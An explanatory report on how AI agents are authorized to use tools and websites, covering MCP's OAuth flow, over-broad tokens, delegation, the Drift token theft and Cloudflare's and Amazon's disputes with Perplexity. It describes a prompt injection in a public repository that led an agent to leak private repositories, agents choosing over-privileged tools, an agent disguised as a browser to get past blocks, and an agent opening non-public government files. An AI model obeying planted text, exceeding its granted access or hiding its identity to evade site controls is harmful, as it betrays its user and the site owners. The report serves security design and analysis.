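Unpaid evaluators also have a reason to be cautious, because the developer decides whom to invite back. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would hamper embedded evaluators, who need staff to tell them where to look. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and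 limits on access.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings do not influence decisions about development. Neither Anthropic's publication rules nor OpenAI's terms for Apollo require the company to delay a model because of a bad report.

Evaluators don't face the same risk of exclusion when they test open-weight models. In 2025 METR assessed DeepSeek and Qwen models without the involvement of the Chinese companies that develop them, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The developer of an open-weight model can still keep its training records and internal tests secret.

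## Tools and the authorization of outside agents

In the cases so far, an outsider wanted access to a model. When an AI agent requests access to a tool, the model is on the client's side, and the provider is whoever runs the tool, such as a bank or an electricity company. Often the provider knows only that one of its customers is using the agent.

Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and, according to the MCP blog, later donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. A provider runs an MCP server, which lists the available tools and runs them when called. The agent's software, the MCP client, reads the list and sends the calls. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. In July 2026 the MCP project reported nearly half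 a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

MCP bases authorization on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password, such as when someone lets a scheduling app read their online calendar.

### From the first refusal to renewal

Suppose the electricity company from the opening example runs an MCP server, and the woman's agent needs to read her bills. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version dated 28 July 2026, sets out the following steps.

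1. **Refusal.** The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and gives the address of a document about itself. It should also name the scope the request needs, such as reading bills.
2. **Discovery.** The document names the authorization server, which issues tokens for this MCP server. The electricity company may run it or use a separate identity provider.
3. **Registration.** The client gives the authorization server an identifier, so that the server knows which program is asking.
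4. **Consent.** The client opens the authorization server's page in the woman's browser. She logs in, sees the client's name, and approves or refuses. If she approves, the browser returns a code to the client.
5. **Token.** The client exchanges the code for an access token. It has to name the MCP server it wants to use and prove that it is the program that started the process.
6. **Check on each call.** The client sends the token with every request. The MCP server must check that the token is valid and meant for this server, and it refuses calls outside the token's scope.
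7. **Wider scope.** When the server refuses a call because the scope is too narrow, it should name the scopes the call needs. The client can then go back to the woman for consent.
8. **Expiry and renewal.** The server refuses an expired token. If the client also holds a refresh token, it can use that to get a new access token without asking the woman again. The authorization server decides whether to issue refresh tokens at all.

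As in zero trust, the authorization server decides whether to grant access, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server enforces that decision. Tying each token to one server stops a dishonest tool provider from taking a token it receives and using it at the user's bank. According to a draft of the MCP security rules, this works only if the authorization server can issue such tokens. An older authorization server may issue a token that isn't tied to any MCP server, and the MCP server should reject it.

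Authorization is optional in MCP, so a provider can offer tools that anyone may call. An MCP server that the user's own computer starts and talks to directly doesn't use the authorization flow. It takes its credentials from the computer's settings, without a consent page.

### How an unknown agent registers

The developer of an ordinary application registers it in advance with each service it will use, but an agent may need a server that its developer has never heard of. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends that in this case the client use a web address as its identifier. The authorization server fetches a document from that address and checks that the identifier in it matches the address exactly. It also checks that the document lists the return address where the client wants the authorization code sent.

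This method replaces dynamic registration, in which a client signed itself up at each authorization server. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the method, trust comes from the client's own domain. The method was still a draft standard in July 2026, when Parecki and Smith published a revision of *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (2026).

Control of a web address is weak evidence, comparable to the email check when someone opens an API account. It shows that the client comes from a certain domain, but a fraudster can buy a domain for a few dollars. The client also chooses the name that the user sees on the consent page. Model Context Protocol's *security considerations* therefore require that page to also show the host name of the return address, and allow authorization servers to accept only domains they trust. A bank could, for example, admit a dozen well-known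 agents and refuse the rest.

Companies can also take the decision away from individual users. Under an MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an administrator decides which servers employees may use, and employees are connected when they first log in. This spares them a series of consent pages, but one careless decision by the administrator affects the whole workforce.

### What has changed since 2025

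| Version | Change to authorization |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The worked example has the MCP server issue its own tokens, although a separate authorization server is allowed |
| June 2025 | MCP servers must publish which authorization server they use |
| November 2025 | Clients can ask for further scopes when they need them |
| July 2026 | Clients must check who issued an authorization response if it names an issuer; dynamic registration is deprecated |

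The March entry comes from that month's specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and the November entry comes from the list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025). *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* gives the date of the June requirement.

The issuer check guards agents that use many services against an attacker who runs one authorization server and tries to trick a client into sending it a code that another server issued. The July version also stops clients from reusing credentials from one authorization server at another. The authorization changes apply established OAuth practice to agents that deal with many owners' systems and may keep working long after the user has left. None of the changes is a new idea, as Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*.

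Another July change makes enforcement easier. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), each web request to an MCP server must now name the tool in a header, which other software can read without opening the message. A company can therefore put a gateway in front of its servers and block a tool that deletes records, whichever agent calls it. The project has moved its next version from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, according to its roadmap.

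### A token that opens too much

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep their projects in repositories. A user asks it to summarize the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository. The assistant holds a classic GitHub token with the "repo" scope.

| | What the task needs | What the token opens |
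|---|---|---|
| Tools | Two, both read-only | About 40, of which 16 can write |
| Repositories | One | Every one the user can access |

If the user can access 50 repositories and every tool works on all of them, the token allows about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, but the task needs only two. The token is valid, since GitHub issued it at the user's request, and every call the assistant makes with it will pass the check.

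GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, and one that could only read this repository would have been enough. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and the one after that might involve another repository. The user then has to create a new token for each task or leave a broad one in place.

Many people evidently leave broad permissions in place. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found excess rights in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. They also cite a vendor's analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. Some unused permissions are needed for emergencies, but those can hardly make up the other 99%.

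Agents don't reliably choose a less privileged tool when it would be enough. In one cited study of 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. A provider therefore can't issue a broad token and rely on the agent to use only the permissions it needs.

A system can ask the user to approve each extra right, but people get used to clicking "yes". One vendor reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. A more useful measure would be how often users approve requests they should refuse.

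### An agent that follows a stranger's instructions

A broad token is dangerous when the agent holding it reads hostile text. Parkinson and colleagues describe an attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The agent was a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler that overwrote the billing file, because it used its user's authority for the attacker's purpose. A fine-grained token limited to the public repository would have prevented the theft.

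Surapani and colleagues explain why the token check can't detect this. A provider needs to know whose authority a call uses and where the text that prompted the call came from, but the token identifies only the authority.

In the GitHub attack, the agent could read private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Each ability is useful and fairly safe without the other two. Together they let a stranger write text that causes the agent to send out private data, even though GitHub would permit each call separately. A rule applied to one call at a time therefore has to take into account what the agent has already read.

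An MCP server can become a confused deputy if it forwards requests to another company's service under a single client identity. Once a user has approved that identity, the service might not show another consent page when a different agent connects through the same server, so the new agent would be covered by the earlier approval. The MCP security rules require such a server to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before forwarding anything.

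### Agents that delegate to other agents

An agent often gives part of its task to another agent, which may belong to a different company. The basic safety rule is that each step may only keep or narrow the rights it received:

rights of the last agent ⊆ rights of the agent before it ⊆ … ⊆ rights of the user.

If a utility customer's agent can read only her bills and meter readings, no agent further down the chain of delegation should be able to change her bank details.

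OAuth handles chains of delegation between agents poorly. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, describe a coding agent that passes work to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf. With OAuth, this would take several nested tokens, whose contents stay fixed once issued. If the developer decides after the work has started to limit the ticketing agent to office hours, somebody has to issue new tokens.

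Some systems use tokens that a holder can restrict but not expand, so an agent can add "meter readings only" before passing the token on. Cryptography prevents the next agent from removing the restriction. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), points out that the right restriction still has to be chosen, and that in some designs a language model chooses it.

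Revocation is harder when an agent receives rights through two chains of delegation. Suppose the woman and her husband share the electricity account. Her assistant can read bills and meter readings, and it passes the right to read meter readings to a tariff agent that compares price plans. His budgeting agent can read bills, and it passes the right to read bills to the same tariff agent. Then the woman dismisses her assistant.

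| Agent | Rights before | Rights after |
|---|---|---|
| Her assistant | Bills, meter readings | None |
| His budgeting agent | Bills | Bills |
| Tariff agent | Meter readings through her assistant, bills through his agent | Bills |

If the company revoked only the assistant's rights, the tariff agent would keep reading meter data without anyone's authorization. If the company cut off the tariff agent completely, it would break the husband's arrangement. Zhou and Zhang describe a 2026 system, VERA, that records delegations as a graph and lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent path remains valid. To get the result in the table, the company also has to record which right came by which path. If it stores only the combined list "bills, meter readings", it can't tell what to remove.

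Even correct revocation may come too late to stop work already under way. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can keep working after the first agent has changed its plan. The tariff agent also keeps any meter readings it has already copied.

The last agent in a chain can also misunderstand the task, even when its rights are narrower. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that small misunderstandings can spread quickly along the chain if every agent carries out any instruction that breaks no firm rule. They want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person to check. They also want stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than on drafting an email.

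Separate agents can also combine permissions that look harmless one by one. One agent might copy customer records into a shared folder, for example, while another reads that folder and sends emails outside the company. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such pairs before an attack. He arranges a company's resources in a tree and measures the distance between two of them as

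distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. Two resources that share only the company as a whole (D = 0) are 0.5 apart before the sensitivity factor, and two in the same department (D = 1) are 0.125 apart. If one agent can influence another, and their combined permissions span a distance above a limit that the company sets, the method flags the pair for review.

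A flagged pair is a possible attack route, not evidence that anyone has used it. If a large company sets a low limit, the method could flag nearly every pair. Parisel demonstrates the method on an illustrative company, so it is unclear how many of the warnings a real security team would find useful.

### Authorization that changes with the task

Several proposals from 2026 try to give an agent more rights when a task needs them and revoke them afterwards. Parkinson and colleagues call their version elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small set of permanent rights and can get others for a limited time, within bounds that its owner sets. Each temporary right uses part of a budget that refills over time. When the agent plans its work, it sees how much of the budget each option would use, so it can choose one that uses less or return a right early.

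The price depends on how powerful the right is and on what the agent already has. As a possible scale, Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or other people's rights. A multiplier then makes dangerous combinations expensive:

multiplier = 1 / (1 − share of the forbidden combination already present).

The GitHub theft combined text from strangers, private data and a way to send information out. With one of the three present, the multiplier is 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third at any price. An agent that had read strangers' issues in a public repository could still borrow access to a private one, but could not then post anything in public.

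Returning the private repository wouldn't reset the count, because the agent would still have the private code in its working memory. The restriction lasts until the owner starts a new task with an empty memory. This would have blocked the reported theft, but it would also block ordinary work, such as when a programmer wants the agent to read a public bug report, find the cause in private code and post a reply. Parkinson and colleagues present the design without testing it and call its practical performance an open question.

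Permissions can also become inappropriate when circumstances change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes ACCA, a system that keeps checking whether the evidence behind a permission still holds. A company might let a trading agent place orders on its own because it performed well in tests under normal market conditions. If the market becomes much more volatile, those tests no longer justify the permission, even though the agent and its token haven't changed. ACCA could then lower the agent's trading limit or require a person to approve each order.

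ACCA numbers each version of an agent's authority. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order under version 41 and queues it. Before the order leaves, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit, and the authority moves to version 42. A checkpoint at the exit rejects the old approval because it relied on the earlier limit, so the order needs a new one.

Shajari tested ACCA in front of a simulated broker, using prepared scenarios that covered denying requests by default, reducing and later restoring authority, and rejecting outdated orders. Such tests can show that the software follows its design in one field, and Shajari claims no more than that. They can't measure how often ACCA would stop real attacks or delay legitimate trades.

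Ibrahim and Li keep delegations in a live graph instead of in tokens. Their system checks the graph at each request and can apply conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "only inside the company's network". It adds these rules to a company's existing permissions without rewriting those permissions. They support the design with mathematical proofs and measure the delay it adds on large artificial permission sets. These speed tests give little evidence about whether people would write good delegation rules.

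In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a system in which one model plans from the user's request alone and another reads untrusted text but can't call tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and applies security rules before each tool call. On AgentDojo, a test with 97 everyday agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantee, while an agent without the protection completed 84%.

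Wrong refusals matter more for agents than for people because one task may involve many calls. Suppose a check wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate calls and a task takes 30 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. To keep that chance at 5%, the check could wrongly refuse only about 1 call in 585. The delay from the checks would probably matter less. At an assumed 50 milliseconds each, 30 checks add 1.5 seconds, while a person can take hours to answer one approval request.

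### The Drift token theft of August 2025

The MCP flow ends with token renewal and has no revocation step, although OAuth has a separate standard for revocation. How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how a server checks tokens. If it checks every call with the authorization server, a revoked token fails at once. Many servers instead check the token's signature and expiry time, which is faster but lets a revoked token work until it expires. Short-lived access tokens limit the damage, unless a thief also has the refresh token and can keep getting new ones.

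The theft of tokens from Drift shows what revocation can achieve at scale. Drift, owned by Salesloft, was an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Companies could connect it to other services, most importantly Salesforce, where many firms keep their sales and support records. Drift stored the OAuth tokens for these connections.

Mandiant, the security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, found that an intruder had accessed Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens. According to Google, which owns Mandiant, the intruder used the tokens to export data from Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August.

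The tokens gave access to records of support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities. Google concluded that the intruder mainly wanted passwords and access keys that people had pasted into these records, such as keys to Amazon's cloud. It estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. On 9 August the intruder also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

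| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Revoked all active access and refresh tokens that linked Drift to Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google | Announced that it had revoked the tokens for Drift's email connection and switched off its link to Google Workspace |
| 28 August | Salesforce | Disabled its other connections to Salesloft's products |
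| 5 September | Salesloft | Took Drift offline |

The intruder used genuine tokens at the service they were meant for and didn't have to trick a model, so tying each token to one server, as MCP now requires, wouldn't have helped. Restricting where requests could come from did help Okta, a company that sells login systems. It reported that an attempt to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account failed because it accepted connections only from approved network addresses. OpenAI applies the same kind of restriction by default to API requests for GPT-6 Cyber.

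Narrower scopes would also have reduced the loss. A chat agent that passes on sales enquiries needs to look up contacts and create records, but it rarely needs to export years of support cases. A limit on data volume might have raised an alarm, because Cloudflare reported that the intruder copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes.

The mass revocation on 20 August worked because all the Salesforce connections ran through one application, so Salesloft and Salesforce could cut them off without waiting for hundreds of customers to act. But this came 12 days after the misuse began, and it cut off honest companies' chat agents along with the intruder.

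They could not revoke the passwords and keys inside the stolen records, because those belonged to other systems. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the data and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. No record linked such secrets to Drift, so every other affected organisation had to search its data for them and ask each system's owner to cancel them.

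## Websites that refuse AI crawlers and agents by default

An AI agent needs a token to read a private account, but most web pages require no login, so the server sends them to anyone who requests them. That includes crawlers, which are programs that fetch pages automatically, usually by following links. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes, and AI developers use them to collect training text. AI assistants also fetch single pages to answer a user's question.

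For about 30 years, websites generally admitted web crawlers unless the owner objected. In 2025, one of the companies that carry much of the web's traffic began to reverse that default for AI crawlers.

### robots.txt

Website owners traditionally object to crawling through a text file called robots.txt. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site, according to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Search engines adopted it voluntarily. It did not become a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, until 2022.

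The owner puts the file at a fixed address on the site. Each group of rules names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should stay out of. These two lines ask OpenAI's training crawler to leave the whole site alone:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

A robots.txt file doesn't prevent a server from sending forbidden pages to a crawler. IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol* says that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge crawlers, reported that the share of AI bots' requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in such figures, and some of the requests came from assistants fetching a page for a user, which their developers don't regard as crawling.

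Under the IETF standard for robots.txt, a lack of rules counts as permission, since a group without rules "implicitly allows everything". An owner can ask every crawler to stay out and then list exceptions, but that also turns away small search engines and archives the owner has never heard of. Most owners who object instead name the crawlers they don't want, so they have to keep up with new ones. In September 2026 Amazon used its file to ask 99 named agents to stay off its entire shop, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). Amazon couldn't list Meta's new assistant, Muse, because Meta hadn't published a user-agent name for it.

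### Cloudflare's default block and paid crawling

Cloudflare runs servers that stand between websites and their visitors, mainly to speed up pages and stop attacks. It can therefore block a crawler before its request reaches the site, which robots.txt can't do. CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) puts Cloudflare's share of the web at about 20%.

On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they had permission or a payment agreement. Owners could already block crawlers when they set up a site, but crawlers had access if the owner did nothing. Now crawlers are blocked from a new site unless its owner allows them. AI companies can also state whether a crawler collects pages for training, for answering questions or for search, according to Technology Decisions' *Cloudflare has changed how AI crawlers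 scrape the internet* (2025). An owner can then admit a search crawler and refuse a training crawler, but relies on the company to state the purpose truthfully.

Cloudflare also began testing a scheme called pay per crawl, which works as follows:

1. The owner decides whether each crawler gets in free, pays or stays out, and sets one price per request for the whole site.
2. When a crawler that has to pay asks for a page, Cloudflare answers with the web's rarely used code 402, "Payment Required", and the price.
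3. The crawler repeats the request and agrees to the price. It can also state in its first request the most it will pay.
4. Cloudflare sends the page and records the charge. It later collects the money from the crawler's operator and passes it to the owner.

Cloudflare justified the change by arguing that AI had broken the arrangement in which sites let search engines copy their pages and got visitors in return. According to Cloudflare's figures for June 2025, reported by TechCrunch, Google's crawler fetched 14 pages for each visitor Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's fetched 73,000.

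If each visitor earns a site 2 cents in advertising, Google's crawling brings the site about $1,430 per million pages fetched, and OpenAI's brings about $12. To earn as much from OpenAI's crawling as from Google's, the owner would have to charge OpenAI about a seventh of a cent per page. That is cheap for a developer that wants one article, but a crawl of ten billion pages would cost about $14 million.

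There is little evidence of what the block has achieved. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in December 2025 that the company had blocked 416 billion AI bot requests since 1 July, or roughly 2.7 billion a day. That count doesn't isolate the effect of the new default, because many owners had chosen to block AI crawlers before it existed, and it doesn't measure publishers' income. When Cloudflare announced more tools a year after the change, Prince said he was "thrilled with the benefits", according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Arms Website Owners in Fight Against AI Crawlers*, but he was judging his own company's product.

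However, an independent study, *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025), estimated that large publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt had 23% less total traffic and 14% fewer human visitors than they would have had without blocking. This may be because AI assistants send fewer readers to sites they can't read. Publishers chose whether to block, so part of the gap may have other causes. Still, a site owner can't assume that blocking will leave traffic unchanged.

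### How an agent signs its requests

A site that refuses AI programs by default needs a reliable way to recognise the ones it wants to admit. The name in a request is weak evidence because a program can send any name. Lists of network addresses are better, but addresses change, and many customers of a cloud company may share them.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, uses cryptographic signatures instead. Meunier (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, presented the first drafts to the IETF's web group in May 2025. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the aim as letting servers verify the identity of automated clients "with confidence". The process takes four steps.

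1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own domain.
2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers the name of the site and the period for which the signature is valid. A header called Signature-Agent tells the site where to find the directory.
3. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare on its behalf, gets the public key and checks the signature and the times.
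4. The site applies its own rule. It may admit the agent, charge it, slow it down or refuse it.

Because the signature covers the site's name, a dishonest site can't reuse it to pose as the agent elsewhere. A site can revoke an agent's access by changing its rule, which takes effect at the next request. If someone steals the private key, the operator removes the matching public key from its directory, but a site that has stored a copy may keep accepting the thief's signatures for a while.

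The signature proves who controls the agent's domain and key, but not how the agent will behave. An operator can sign every request and still overload the site, or train a model on pages it said it wanted for search. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a card on which an operator states its purpose and expected request rate. A site can measure the rate, but it has to trust the operator about the purpose.

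A signature also does not show that a user gave permission. A shopping agent would sign the same way for an account's owner and for a thief with the owner's password.

| Evidence | What the site learns | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the request | What the program calls itself | Send another name |
| Network address | Which network the request came from | Rent addresses elsewhere |
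| Signature | Which operator holds the key | Send no signature |
| User's token | What the user has allowed | Steal the token |

Operators can evade the scheme most easily by leaving out the signature. If a site blocks signed AI agents but admits any program that looks like an ordinary browser, honest operators get less access than dishonest ones. Operators benefit from signing only where sites treat unsigned bots more harshly than signed ones, which requires sites to detect the unsigned bots.

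The standard wasn't finished by autumn 2026. It began as a personal draft by Meunier and Major, which had "no formal standing" at the IETF, according to its status page. An IETF working group then took over the work. The group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, according to a blog guide called *web-bot-auth*. In September it was still revising the main document, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (IETF, 2026).

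Companies began signing and checking requests without waiting for the final version. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025, and Amazon lets customers sign the requests of agents that run in its cloud browser. Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon's web firewall can check signatures for the sites they protect. So adoption has gone furthest among large companies, while according to Amazon, agents such as Muse still browse without identifying themselves.

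### Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity

Cloudflare keeps a list of verified bots that its customers' sites can let through. On 4 August 2025 it removed Perplexity, a company whose search engine answers questions from web pages, from the list. Cloudflare said Perplexity had disguised some of its requests to reach sites that refused it.

Cloudflare set up several new websites that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in their robots.txt files, and added a rule blocking Perplexity's declared crawlers. When it asked Perplexity's service about the sites, it got detailed answers about their content. Cloudflare said that when Perplexity's declared crawler was blocked, requests followed from changing network addresses, sent by a program that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. It put this traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawlers.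 In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had misunderstood the traffic and the technology. It said the millions of requests came from BrowserBase, a company that runs automated browsers for many clients, and that Perplexity's own share was fewer than 45,000 a day. It also argued that an assistant isn't a crawler when it fetches a page a user asked about, because it acts for that user and doesn't build a store of other people's pages.

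The test sites are good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages whose owner had refused it, because it answered questions about their content. They are weaker evidence for the daily totals, which Perplexity disputed and outsiders couldn't check. Cloudflare also sells crawler blocking, so it stood to benefit from publicity about the episode.

Perplexity's argument about users has some basis in the standard, whose example of a crawler is a search engine program that follows links to build an index. But an agent acting for a user can still identify its operator. If it poses as a person's browser, the website's owner can't decide whether to treat it as a crawler or as a reader's assistant.

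### Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over the Assistant in its Comet browser, which can log into a customer's Amazon account, look for products and buy them. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs", as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports.

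The customer had agreed to the agent's access, but Amazon had refused it. The disagreement can be described using Lampson's access matrix. Amazon holds that its customers' right to use the shop has no copy flag, so they can't pass it to an outside company. Perplexity holds that no right is transferred, because the Assistant is only a tool the customer uses.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit appeals court had held that a company broke this law by continuing to access Facebook, with Facebook users' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney followed that case and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the lawsuit continues. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents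 had obtained, according to the law firm's summary on Mondaq. The Ninth Circuit suspended the ban while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

Several civil liberties and technology groups supported Perplexity. The ACLU and Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute jointly filed *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), and Mozilla backed EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The ACLU and the institute urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

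On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the facts the court relied on. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the user's computer to carry out on Amazon's site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person", as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

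Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the appeals court either. Amazon argued partly that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. The court wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The ruling covers only the CFAA and a similar California law and leaves contract claims open, so it does not establish a general right to send an agent to any website. Cooley warns that a developer runs a greater risk if its own servers contact the website. The law may therefore favour agents that work through the user's computer, which are also the hardest for a site to tell from the user.

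Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026), but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. The complaint relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

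Eslinger (2026) reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable. The appeals court's reasoning about users may not protect the company against that claim, because employees testing a product on Amazon's site are not shopping there as customers. By 1 December the judge had dismissed some of the amended claims but let those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. Those claims may depend on whether that version also works through the user's own device. The user's consent probably protects the agent's developer from the hacking law in cases like the one the appeals court considered, but it is still unclear whether consent is also a defence to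 a claim that the site's terms were breached.

No court has ordered Amazon to admit agents, and Amazon can still block them itself. It blocked Meta's agent Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see users' passwords. Constantin reports that Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

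The popup that Muse users saw cited Amazon's Conditions of Use. Search Engine Journal points out that this contract binds the shopper, not Meta. The appeals court had said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users. If Amazon enforces those terms strictly, customers could lose their accounts because of how Meta built its agent.

### Files within an agent's reach

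In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. If the agent had signed its request, the portal's operator would have known whose agent it was and whom to call afterwards. The signature alone would not have blocked access, because the server must also check it and have a rule to apply. A robots.txt file would not have blocked access either, and listing private folders in it shows anyone who reads it where they are.

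The portal needed to check each request for a file and refuse anyone without a right to it, which is called complete mediation. This works against people and against agents, whether or not the agents sign their requests. Without it, non-public files stay private only as long as nobody finds their addresses, and an agent can try far more addresses than a person would.

A site also can't block crawlers from copies of its content that others hold. Reddit is suing several companies that it accuses of scraping its users' posts from Google's search results for clients such as Perplexity. Koenig (2026) reports in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* that in December 2026 a New York judge largely refused to dismiss the claims against one of them, the Lithuanian company Oxylabs, which had cited its legitimate uses and foreign base in its defense.

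### Who gains and who loses

Publishers have a good claim to decide who copies their work in bulk. Crawling uses their server capacity, and when an assistant answers from an article, the publisher can lose the visit that would have paid for it. A default block helps small sites most, because their owners rarely have time to keep track of every new crawler. But paid crawling probably won't earn a small site much. If AI crawlers fetched a local newspaper's pages 100,000 times a month at a seventh of a cent per page, the newspaper would receive about $140 a month.

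In 2025 Google used the same crawler for ordinary search and for the AI summaries above its results, so a site that blocked the crawler would also have disappeared from search results. Publishers could block OpenAI's crawler at little risk but could hardly block Google's. The default block therefore put Google's competitors at a disadvantage, even though Google also uses publishers' pages to answer questions.

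Researchers and archives also lose access when websites block AI crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues found that in a single year, robots.txt restrictions closed off at least 5% of the text in C4, a large public collection of web pages, and over 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. These restrictions affect university researchers as well as AI companies, and a large developer can buy a licence more easily than a university can. Some news publishers have also restricted the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, because they fear AI companies will take articles from its copies.

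Blocking agents can shut out people who depend on them, such as a blind customer who might use one to get through a shop's cluttered pages. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people who were wrongly refused access to complain, but on the web a company between the site and its visitors may refuse the request, so the site's owner may never learn of the mistake. An owner can reduce the harm by admitting signed agents that act for one user at a moderate rate, even if it refuses bulk crawlers.

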